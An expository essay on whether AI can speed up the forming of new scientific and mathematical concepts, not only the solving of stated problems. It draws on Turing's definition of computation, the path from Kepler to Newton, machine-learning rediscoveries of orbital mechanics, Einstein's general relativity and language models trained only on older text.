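# Whether AI can speed up the forming of new concepts, and not only the solving of stated problems

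## Forming a concept and solving a stated problem

In research, forming a concept means finding the definitions or distinctions that let people state a vague question exactly or replace it with a better one. A question becomes a stated problem when its terms are clear enough for others to check a proposed answer, and problem solving starts at that point. In 2026, AI systems became very good at solving stated problems in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several they settled that had been open for decades. In November, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. There is much less evidence on whether AI also speeds up concept formation.

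### The decision problem, 1928 to 1936

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that determines whether any given statement of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Logicians still call this problem by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

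Only half of this question was a stated problem. If someone had produced such a procedure, other logicians could have checked that it worked without a general account of what a procedure is. A negative answer is harder, because a proof that no procedure exists has to cover all procedures, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires a definition of "procedure". In 1928 logicians had only the informal idea of a method that a person can carry out with pencil and paper by following fixed rules.

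Several logicians tried to make the idea of a procedure exact in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel, building on work by Jacques Herbrand, defined a class of functions on the whole numbers. Alonzo Church used a notation for functions that he had invented. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. In 1936 Church and Turing separately proved that no procedure can decide, for every logical formula, whether it is valid. Turing first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine does print it. A procedure for deciding validity would therefore also decide whether any machine prints the symbol, which is impossible. Once Turing had his definition of a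 machine, this step took him only a few pages.

The rival definitions turned out to describe the same functions, which is a large part of the reason for thinking them right. Nobody can prove them right, because they have to be compared with an informal idea. A definition can't be correct beyond dispute in the way that an answer to a stated problem can.

### Language models, agents, reinforcement learning and Lean

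Most AI systems in 2026 are built on language models. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write, it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions fit a very large body of text.

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it carry out a long task by itself. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a literature search or a computer program, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Engineers call this software a harness, and the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

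In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each result, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to success more likely. It therefore works best on tasks whose results can be scored quickly and with little effort.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A successful check shows that the proof follows from the definitions as written, but not that those definitions capture what people had in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with some 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement was faithful to the informal one.

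### Where a stated problem enters the research cycle

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work, with the answers encrypted, and invited people to try AI systems on them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematical research into three stages: creating and selecting questions; developing theories for approaching them, including new definitions; and finding and proving the answers. The test covers only the last stage, which the mathematicians call the most well-specified and most measurable. In their view, most of the important parts of modern research consist of working out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can answer it.

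In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe research as a cycle and consider discovering conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proof. A stated problem enters this cycle late, after somebody has decided that the question is worth asking and defined its terms.

AI systems now do very well from that point on. In the project's June test, at least one of four systems gave an acceptable solution to seven of ten problems. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, an academic team's harness named ProofCouncil, solved nine out of ten, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. At least one system solved each of the ten problems. These scores don't measure the earlier stages, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing those.

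The order of the cycle is not strict, however. The Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are really spheres, was a stated problem for about a century before Grigori Perelman proved it. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that his proof became possible only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. New concepts can thus be formed after a problem is stated and before it is solved. A machine that solves a stated problem may, in principle, have formed a concept on the way, and one has to examine the solution to find out whether it did.

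Concepts also change after a result is proved. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a last stage that follows proof and verification. By then, others have digested the result, and textbooks restate it in its natural generality, with what he calls its right proof rather than its first. He considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least open to optimization by AI. Many definitions also take their final form at this stage.

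### Grades of novelty

Research can be novel to different degrees. Recombination solves a problem by joining known concepts in a new way, as when number theorists connected elliptic curves with modular forms to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Extension carries a known concept beyond its original range, as when algebraists allowed exponents to be fractions, so that a power of one half means a square root. The most novel research introduces a concept that lets people ask new questions. Turing's machine, for example, let people ask in exact terms which problems no procedure can solve. These three degrees correspond roughly to the philosopher Margaret Boden's combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity, which Duede summarizes in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*.

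The borders between these grades are disputable, partly because every new definition uses older words. Turing's machine consists of a tape, some symbols and a table of rules, and one could call it a recombination of these. In Lean, each definition literally expands into earlier ones until only primitive notions remain. The text of a definition is therefore a poor guide to its grade, and what people could do with the definition afterwards is a better one.

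Whether a concept seems new or an extension of earlier work also depends on how one describes it. In a lecture he began preparing in 1853, Bernhard Riemann introduced the general notion of a manifold, a space of any number of dimensions whose geometry one can study from within. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives it as an example of mathematics that seems to come out of nowhere. But Riemann's teacher Carl Friedrich Gauss had already studied curved surfaces from within, so the manifold can also be described as an extraordinary extension of Gauss's work.

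Opinions on which grade AI has reached should be read with their dates in mind. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and a member of the First Proof group, said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Most of the year's major results came later. Avigad, writing in October after many of them, still described the AI solutions to open problems as cobbled together from available techniques, which is recombination, though he allowed that this might change soon. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an approach creative, though according to Duede they largely agree that luck, random trial and mechanically checking every possibility do not. Modern AI search falls somewhere between mechanical checking and insight, and Liu calls the exact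 location of the line debatable.

### Four questions to put to any case

Labels such as "creative" do little to settle whether an AI system formed a new concept. It is more useful to ask, for each claimed case, whether someone gave the system its target, whether someone gave it the components of the concept, who chose among the candidates, and whether the concept proved useful beyond the original problem.

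Who supplies the target matters, because knowing what to look for is often most of the difficulty. If designers tell a program which quantity to predict and it rediscovers a famous law, it has solved a stated problem, even if the search was impressive. The same is true, though harder to notice, when the designers stop the program as soon as it produces the result they hoped for.

The ingredients given to a program are harder to audit. The cognitive scientists Dubova and Goldstone (2023) argue in *Carving joints into nature* that scientific concepts shape the evidence by which scientists later judge them. For example, researchers measure more accurately along the dimensions that their concepts mark as important, and seldom run studies to look for differences among things they have put in one class. A table of data therefore reflects the concepts of whoever chose its columns, and a program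 that receives only the right columns has received part of the answer. The problem is worse with language models, because their training text may contain the concept under another name.

If a program prints a thousand candidate definitions and a mathematician notices the good one, the program has only supplied raw material, and the judgment was the mathematician's. There can be many candidates to choose from. Dubova and Goldstone note that historians have traced hundreds of alternative periodic systems in chemistry, arranged as helices, circles and pyramids, and they suggest that Dmitri Mendeleev's table may have won partly by historical accident. This kind of judgment is also hard to train. Avigad, crediting Matthew Ballard, remarks that no reinforcement-learning setup could have evaluated Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were diffuse and took far too long to arrive.

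A concept is fruitful, and not merely new, if it solves problems other than the one that prompted it or leads to questions that nobody could ask before. Only further work can show this, and that takes time. Riemann's lecture appeared in print in 1868, and Einstein's theory of general relativity, which depends on its geometry, came in 1915. The time between when a concept is proposed and when there is good evidence that it is the right one is its verification delay. For any concept that an AI system proposed in 2026, the delay has hardly begun, so a lack of further work so far counts only weakly against it. Later success is also imperfect evidence, because scientists organize their experiments around a concept once they adopt it, and some of its apparent success comes from that.

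Few human achievements would fully satisfy all of these questions. Hilbert and Ackermann gave Turing his target, although they asked for a procedure and not for a definition of one. He already had formal logic, and he found the other ingredients by thinking about what a person does when calculating on paper. Other logicians compared his definition with its rivals. His work clearly satisfies only the question about further work, since the theory of computation rests on it. The questions are better read as matters of degree, with the same standard for people and machines.

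### Two ways in which AI could speed up concept formation

"AI accelerates concept formation" can mean that AI forms concepts by itself or that it helps people form them faster. The second could be true even if no AI ever forms a new concept, and it could happen in at least four ways.

AI can help people form concepts by making candidate definitions easier to test. A mathematician with a half-formed notion can have an agent compute it on thousands of examples and see where it gives absurd or trivial values. Machine learning can also show which quantities deserve attention. Davies and colleagues, in work that Liu describes, trained neural networks on mathematical data and examined which inputs the predictions depended on, which guided mathematicians to a new theorem in knot theory.

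Searching for counterexamples helps in a similar way, because a counterexample often reveals the condition that a definition or conjecture lacks. Rethlas, an agent that Liu and his collaborators use, took just under five hours to find a counterexample to the claim that the coefficients of certain polynomials attached to matroids always rise to a peak and then fall. Matroids are abstract structures that generalize independence.

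Searching the literature across fields can turn up a concept that one discipline needs and another has had for years under a different name. The search engine that Rethlas uses covers 8.51 million mathematical statements from papers and textbooks. People easily miss what already exists. For example, a Paul Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in January 2026 turned out to have been an exam question in China in 2012.

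Finally, quick proofs can show which definitions are fruitful. A researcher with three rival definitions can ask an agent to try to prove, under each one, the theorems that a good definition should yield, and then keep the definition under which the agent proves the most. The price of such attempts is falling. First Proof put the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on its ten October problems at $36, compared with $117 for OpenAI's entry in June.

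Suppose testing, searching and proving take up a share *p* of the time needed to form a concept, and the rest is spent thinking of candidates and recognizing the good one. If AI makes only the first share *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). With *p* at one half, even instant testing, searching and proving would no more than double the pace.

AI might even slow the forming of new concepts. Tao observes that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, because someone solving a hard problem would develop a new technique, and a community and a theory would grow around it. He expects that optimizing heavily for solved problems will stop these goals from advancing together, and that proofs will accumulate faster than people can understand them. If people form their concepts by struggling with hard problems, machines that remove the struggle may also remove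 the opportunity to form concepts.

Whether solving a stated problem requires forming a new concept depends on the problem. The negative answer to the decision problem required a definition of "procedure", which any solver, human or machine, would have had to supply. Many other stated problems require no new concept. For example, a machine can settle a conjecture by searching for a counterexample and finding one, without changing the concepts around it.

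## Planetary motion: Copernicus, Kepler, Newton and machines given the same data

Between 1543 and 1687, astronomers fitted data about the planets and formed new concepts, and sometimes one person did both. Researchers have since given machines similar data, so we can see which of these steps the machines repeated.

### From circles to a force, 1543 to 1687

In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy described the Earth as at rest and each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved along a larger one. The small circles reproduced the loops that planets such as Mars appear to make against the stars. Finding circles that gave the right position on every date was a stated problem, because anyone could compare the predictions with the sky.

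Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543. He kept the circles, but explained the planets' loops as an effect of watching from a moving Earth. Mars, for example, seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. In Ptolemy's model, a planet's distance required a further assumption, because enlarging all of its circles together did not change the direction in which people saw it. In Copernicus's model, the size of a planet's loops determined its distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's, so astronomers could now ask why the planets had those distances.

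Johannes Kepler proposed an answer in 1596. Astronomers knew of six planets, which leaves five gaps, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Kepler nested one solid in each gap. To test this model, he needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had recorded the planets' positions for decades. In *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 podcast interview with the mathematician, Tao says that Tycho's records were ten times more precise than any before them, and that Kepler's model differed from them by something like 10%.

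Kepler then spent years on the orbit of Mars. Tycho had recorded only directions from the Earth, so Kepler worked out distances by a method that depends on Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Mars returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, but by then the Earth is at a different point of its own orbit. The lines of sight from two observations 687 days apart therefore cross where Mars is. Kepler's best circular model still missed some of Tycho's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Earlier observations were too rough to show so small an error. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

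In 1619 Kepler published his third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.9 years to go around, and both 5.2 cubed and 11.9 squared are about 141. Kepler found the law by fitting a curve to six points, which Tao considers lucky. Johann Bode later fitted a rule to the planets' distances in much the same way. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, both discovered afterwards, also fitted the rule, but Neptune's distance was far from what it predicted, and the rule turned out to be a numerical coincidence.

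Kepler also found the ellipse by fitting data, but to consider it he had to give up the ancient assumption that heavenly bodies move in circles or combinations of circles. That changed what astronomers would accept as an answer, so this step was partly a reframing.

Isaac Newton changed the question from the shape of the orbits to the force that produces them. Part of his answer follows from Kepler's third law. A body that moves steadily around a circle of radius *r* in a time *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Under the third law, *T*² = *kr*³ for a constant *k*, so the acceleration equals 4π²/(*kr*²) and the pull weakens with the square of the distance. Several people suspected this, and in 1684 Edmond Halley asked Newton what path a planet would follow under such a force. By then the inverse-square law was close to a stated problem.

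Newton's *Principia* (1687) defined mass, treated force as something that changes a body's motion rather than maintains it, and proposed that every body attracts every other. With these concepts, the same law could describe a falling stone and the orbiting Moon. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone, and gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the Moon should accelerate about 3,600 times less, which matches its observed motion. The same concepts also explained tides and the paths of comets.

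### A better theory without better predictions

Tao told Patel that Copernicus's theory was much simpler than Ptolemy's but also much less accurate, because astronomers had refined Ptolemy's for more than a millennium. Only Kepler's version was more accurate than Ptolemy's. Tao calls his interest in astronomy amateur and gives no figures, and "much simpler" needs qualifying because Copernicus, like Ptolemy, used small circles on larger ones.

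The argument requires only the weaker claim that Copernicus predicted no better, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If we take any model with the Earth at rest and describe the same motions relative to the Sun, each planet still appears in the same direction from the Earth. Putting the Sun at the centre therefore can't improve any prediction by itself. Any improvement has to come from better shapes and speeds for the orbits, and Copernicus still built his orbits from uniform circular motions.

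His theory also had consequences that looked false. If the Earth travels around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year, and nobody could see this shift. Aristarchus had proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC and met the same objection. The correct reply was that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible, but astronomers did not measure it until 1838. People also thought they would feel the Earth move if it did, because Aristotle's physics held that bodies naturally come to rest. Tao uses this to argue that progress often requires deleting an assumption rather than adding a theory.

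How long Copernicus's idea took to verify depends on which evidence one accepts. Kepler's ellipse came 66 years after the idea, Newton's explanation 144 years after, and the measured shift of a star 295 years after.

### Cheap ideas and slow verification

Patel compares Kepler with a language model running at high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. Over some twenty years, Kepler tried musical harmonies, regular solids and many other ideas, and his third law appears almost as an aside in a book about the harmonies of the planets. Patel suggests that machines could guess this way too, if they had something like Tycho's data to check their guesses against. The regularities they found could then lead to deeper theories, as Kepler's led to Newton's.

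Tao thinks that coming up with hypotheses may no longer be what holds science back. In his view, AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet did for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories for one problem, but somebody still has to find out which are any good. Scientists can reach a consensus on a single paper within a few years, but they have no way of doing so for a thousand proposals a day. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares journals and conferences to narrow old streets that now have to carry cars, and he would rather build separate roads for machine-made mathematics than force it into the existing ones.

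This is a difficulty for reinforcement learning, which depends on quick scores. In 1543, scoring a system on the accuracy of its predictions would not have favored Copernicus over Ptolemy, and the evidence that would have rewarded it for keeping his idea was decades away. Tao adds that an idea's eventual value depends partly on what other people do with it. Base ten is useful largely because everyone uses it, and another design might have become the standard for language models if it had come first. He therefore suspects that reinforcement learning may never work for training systems to judge an idea's fruitfulness, as it does for more localized problems.

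In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Patel makes the same argument about group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and puts its verification delay at perhaps a hundred years. Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, supports him with the history of fifth-degree equations. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for a formula for their solutions by studying how swapping variables changes an expression. Rearranging the four letters in *ab* + *cd*, for instance, produces only three different values, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. Lagrange could not extend the method to the fifth degree, but he had found the right subject to study.

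In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries behind individual equations. The mathematicians who saw his papers rejected them, with some reason, because they were incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville published them in 1846, after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan gave something like a modern treatment in 1870. A reward for solving the stated problem would have gone to Abel and would not have favoured Galois's approach, which turned out to be far more useful. Human experts also failed to recognize its value at first. Sanderson does not claim that recognition always takes a long time. He thinks people could tell right away that Einstein's theory of gravity was good.

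### Would faster testing have shortened the delay?

One reply is that AI may speed up verification too. Some of the tests in this history were quick. Once Newton had his law, he could check it against the Moon's distance and period. Patel contrasts this with Darwin's theory of evolution, which seems simpler but appeared almost two centuries later, and whose evidence had to be gathered from many sources. Kepler spent years on calculations that a computer could now do in seconds. With a computer in 1600, he might have found the ellipse within weeks.

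Other parts of the delay had nothing to do with calculation. Tycho had to watch the planets for decades because they take years to go around the Sun, and astronomers needed better instruments to detect the shift of the stars. Between 1543 and 1600, a faster comparison of predictions would only have shown sooner that Copernicus's were no better. This could have done harm if it had led astronomers to drop his idea.

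Fast calculation speeds up the comparison and also makes it easier to develop an idea that is not yet ahead. A system with Tycho's data could try many curves for both Earth-centred and Sun-centred arrangements and compare the finished versions, without needing to know in advance which arrangement deserved the effort. This argument is therefore strong for the step from Copernicus to Kepler, as long as the data exist and somebody has included ellipses among the curves to try. It is much weaker for Newton's step, because trying more curves doesn't produce a definition of mass.

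Another remedy, suggested by Sanderson, is to reward ideas for compression, or explaining a lot with little. This might have picked out Copernicus's model at once. In Ptolemy's model, every planet has a circle that turns in step with the Sun, and Copernicus replaced all of these with the Earth's single yearly motion. But Kepler's solids were also a very compact explanation of the planets' distances, and only good data counted against them. A reward for compression could help a system decide which ideas to develop, but the system would still have to test them.

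Tao mentions citations and conference talks as possible measurable traces of fruitful ideas. With enough examples, one could perhaps train a system to predict which ideas will leave such traces. But it would learn which ideas scientists adopted, and the records for a new idea would still take years to build up. Patel expects researchers will probably find ways to train for this kind of judgment fairly soon, though he thinks the methods will have to differ from current ones.

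### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

If ideas are now easy to produce, it matters whether machines can produce ideas like Newton's as well as formulas like Kepler's. Asking a language model to repeat the discovery wouldn't settle this because, as Panchekha notes on his blog, every such model has already been trained on the result. Three experiments avoid this problem by training a network only on numbers or by using a program that was given no text.

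Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons system, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a neural network on the first thirty years and kept the last three to check it. The network has one adjustable number for each body and one function that it applies to every pair. The function takes the two bodies' numbers and their relative position and computes a vector. The network predicts a body's acceleration by adding the vectors from all the other bodies and dividing the sum by the body's own number. Training adjusts the function and the numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the data.

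They then looked for a formula that would do the same as the trained function. Symbolic regression is a search through formulas that scores each one on accuracy and brevity. Using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the program tried more than a hundred million formulas on 500 of the function's inputs and outputs, and Newton's law came out best:

*F* = *G* *M*₁*M*₂/*r*²

The adjustable numbers turned out to be estimates of the masses, with an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's function with the formula and refitted the numbers, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network they had extracted it from.

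The network's design already included two of Newton's laws. It divided the sum of the arrows on each body by that body's own number, which is Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, and it had to make the arrows between two bodies equal and opposite, which is his third. The roles of force and mass were therefore set before training began, and only the formula and the values were left to find. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result was possible only with such assumptions, and regard the method as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for them.

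The data also contained some physics. Horizons calculates its positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, and Lemos and colleagues took them as points in space relative to the solar system's centre of mass. Tycho had only directions seen from a moving Earth, so the work of Copernicus and Kepler was already done when the network began. The program chose the formula by itself, using a score people had designed, and the formula proved useful for measuring masses. But the problem it solved had nearly been stated by 1684, and the concepts Newton added to it were part of the input.

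### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did not build Newton's laws into their network. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. On systems outside its training data, its squared error for the next position was about six thousand times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

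This is roughly what Kepler could do, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also acquired something like Newton's concepts. If it had, it should need only a few examples to learn any quantity that depends on them. They made a hundred small data sets, each with a different quantity calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and further trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave different answers for nearly identical physical states and similar answers for very different ones.

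They also trained the network to output the force on a planet, with poor results. When they used symbolic regression to find the law behind its outputs, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed.

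A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work it out from positions alone, which arguably makes the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. After that, only the distance to the Sun varied within a system, and the network still did not give an inverse-square law. They also have to choose in advance which concepts to test for, so the network could in principle have formed some other coherent set. Five unrelated formulas make this unlikely but don't rule it out.

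A result with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction was not enough. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, then to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right. Training had taught them the distinctions they needed to predict moves, and there was little pressure to learn others. The same may be true of orbits, since predicting a planet's position doesn't require a concept of force that also applies elsewhere.

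The four questions have different answers here than for Lemos and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues gave the network neither the target nor the ingredients of Newton's theory, except for positions in space that already included the Sun's. The experiment produced no candidate laws for anyone to choose from. The extra tasks directly tested whether a concept is useful for further tasks, and the network failed them. The contrast with Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues also point out, doesn't establish that a machine finds the law only if people build in Newton's framework, because the two experiments also differ in their networks, data and training. A single fairly small transformer also can't show what larger or differently trained ones would do.

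Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with ten force values per system labelled only as outcomes, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so having a concept in their training text did not guarantee that they would recognize a case of it. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced these three.

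### A program that defines mass

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a program that defines its own physical quantities. It starts with positions, times and the lengths of springs, and can use 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. In each trial, the program selects an experiment and a few quantities, then combines the quantities by arithmetic and differentiation to look for an expression that stays constant or equals zero. It can name a constant expression as a new concept and use it in later trials.

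For example, the program defines a ball's mass as how far the ball stretches a standard spring when hung from it. It can also define mass by how fast the ball oscillates on a spring. The first definition measures how strongly gravity pulls the ball, and the second measures how strongly the ball resists being moved. The program can detect that the two agree numerically, and then it keeps only one.

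The program reached the conservation of energy in several steps. It found that kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays the same in elastic collisions between balls, and then that this fails when there are springs. When a law holds in several experiments but fails in another, the program tries to repair it by adding simple terms. In this case, a term for the energy stored in the spring worked. Further terms covered gravity near the ground and between planets. With a limit of 1,200 trials, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law, in an order that varied from run to run.

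Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to concept formation. Nobody told the program to look for mass or energy, and once it had defined them, it used them in other experiments. Fang and colleagues did give it a more general target, however, by telling it to look for quantities that don't change. Physicists learned only slowly how valuable such quantities are, and they established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, more than 150 years after the *Principia*. The program chose its concepts by this fixed rule, but the researchers picked out the important laws from the fifty or so it produced, and they could recognize them from textbooks.

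Fang and colleagues say in their subtitle that the system works without prior physical knowledge. This is fair for the named quantities, since the program isn't given mass, force or energy, but less fair for the experiments, which resemble a well-planned physics course. One isolates the collision of two balls, another a ball on a spring, and the measurements come from simulations based on Newton's equations. The program also starts with separate categories for quantities that vary, fixed properties of an object and universal constants. It classes both planets and small balls as balls, so a law about one can automatically extend to the other, whereas Newton had to argue that the Moon and a falling stone belong together.

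## General relativity and models trained only on earlier text

Unlike Kepler, who had Tycho's observations to fit, Albert Einstein had almost no observations that contradicted the existing theory when he started to replace Newton's theory of gravity in 1907. The one known exception was Mercury, whose oval orbit slowly turned about 43 seconds of arc per century further than Newton's law predicted. Many astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet near the Sun. A program that scored theories by their errors would have found little to correct. Einstein's theory, general relativity, is therefore a good case for asking whether a machine could have taken the same steps.

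### From a falling observer to the field equations, 1907 to 1915

Einstein looked for a new theory of gravity because Newton's conflicted with his own 1905 special theory of relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, retells what followed, relying on the historian of science John Norton.

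In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Experiments had shown that a body's two masses, its response to gravity and its resistance to acceleration, agree to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why. Because these masses cancel, every body falls with the same acceleration *g*. An observer in a lift that is also falling measures a body's position as *x*′ = *x* − ½*gt*² instead of *x*. The body's acceleration relative to the lift is *g* − *g* = 0, so bodies inside float as if there were no gravity. Conversely, a lift that accelerates through empty space seems to contain gravity.

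Any physicist since Newton could have done this calculation. Einstein's new premise, the equivalence principle, was that the match extends to all of physics. Light crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the lift, so gravity should bend light. By a similar argument, gravity should slow clocks.

Einstein changed a second premise in 1912, when he began to treat gravity as the curvature of spacetime instead of a force. In this view, a falling body follows the straightest path available. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him that Riemann and his successors had already worked out the geometry he needed, but Einstein supplied the idea that it described gravity.

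The remaining task was to find the field equations, which determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. This task was much closer to a stated problem. The equations had to conserve energy, ideally hold in every system of coordinates, and reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and steady and bodies move slowly. Grossmann found a promising measure of curvature, now called the Ricci tensor. Setting it proportional to the matter would have given an equation close to the final one, but he and Einstein concluded that this equation failed to reproduce Newton's law.

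They went wrong by assuming too much about weak gravity. In Einstein's 1912 theory of steady fields, gravity changed the rate of clocks and left space flat. Geometers describe such a field by a formula for the interval *ds* between neighbouring events, in which φ is Newton's gravitational potential and *c* the speed of light:

*ds*² = (1 + 2φ/*c*²)*c*²*dt*² − (*dx*² + *dy*² + *dz*²)

The Ricci tensor rules this out around a body like the Sun. It requires space to curve too:

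*ds*² = (1 + 2φ/*c*²)*c*²*dt*² − (1 − 2φ/*c*²)(*dx*² + *dy*² + *dz*²)

For a slow body, only the first term matters much, and it is the same in both formulas. Newton's law therefore follows from the second formula as well, and Einstein and Grossmann had no need to give up the Ricci tensor. (Light responds to both terms, which is why the final theory predicts twice as much bending as Einstein had calculated in 1911.)

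In 1913 they published a draft theory with more complicated equations that held only in some coordinate systems. It reproduced Newton's law, but it accounted for less than half of Mercury's extra turning. Einstein defended it for two years. In November 1915, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, he returned to the Ricci tensor and presented four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations:

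*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ

The left side measures curvature, the right side describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. Hilbert was able to join in very late, which suggests that Einstein had by then nearly turned his question into a stated problem.

The steps of 1907 and 1912 changed the premises, and most of the work after that was mathematics within them. The mistake of 1913 makes this division less clear. Einstein and Grossmann calculated correctly but reached the wrong result because they had assumed that space stays flat. To correct the mistake, someone had to notice this assumption, which nobody had listed as a requirement.

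### What the cut-off year decides

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed trying to repeat the discovery with a cut-off model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. In the translation in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he wanted to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could reach general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He thinks a system that managed this would have artificial general intelligence. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* dates the remark to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. According to the website Mentat, in May he described a version with a 1905 cut-off and special relativity as the goal, and said current systems "clearly can't" do it.

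The cut-off year determines how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a paper on the bending of light in 1911, so a complete library up to 1911 already contains his first change of premises. A model trained on it would still have to describe gravity as geometry and find the equations. A library up to the end of 1913 would also contain the draft theory, so the test would mostly be of mathematics. A test of the whole discovery would need a cut-off before 1907.

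*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The system may ask for experiments, but the people running the test turn down any that would have been impossible at the time. This is fairer than a single prompt, since scientists also choose what to measure, and it leaves the system to find out which experiments matter.

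### What cut-off models have done so far

Nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to rediscover general relativity with a model trained only on earlier text. The closest is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He then trained it further on old physics texts and used reinforcement learning on what he calls contradictions. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a page on Hugging Face, where he shares his models, the prompts present evidence for the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay, and the model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it.

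One version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. Mentat describes the answers as flashes of relativity from a model that also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". These answers are hard to interpret, because a reader who knows modern physics may have picked them out from many others. Hla has also trained a version on about 40 billion tokens of text up to 1905. He writes in Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* that this text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

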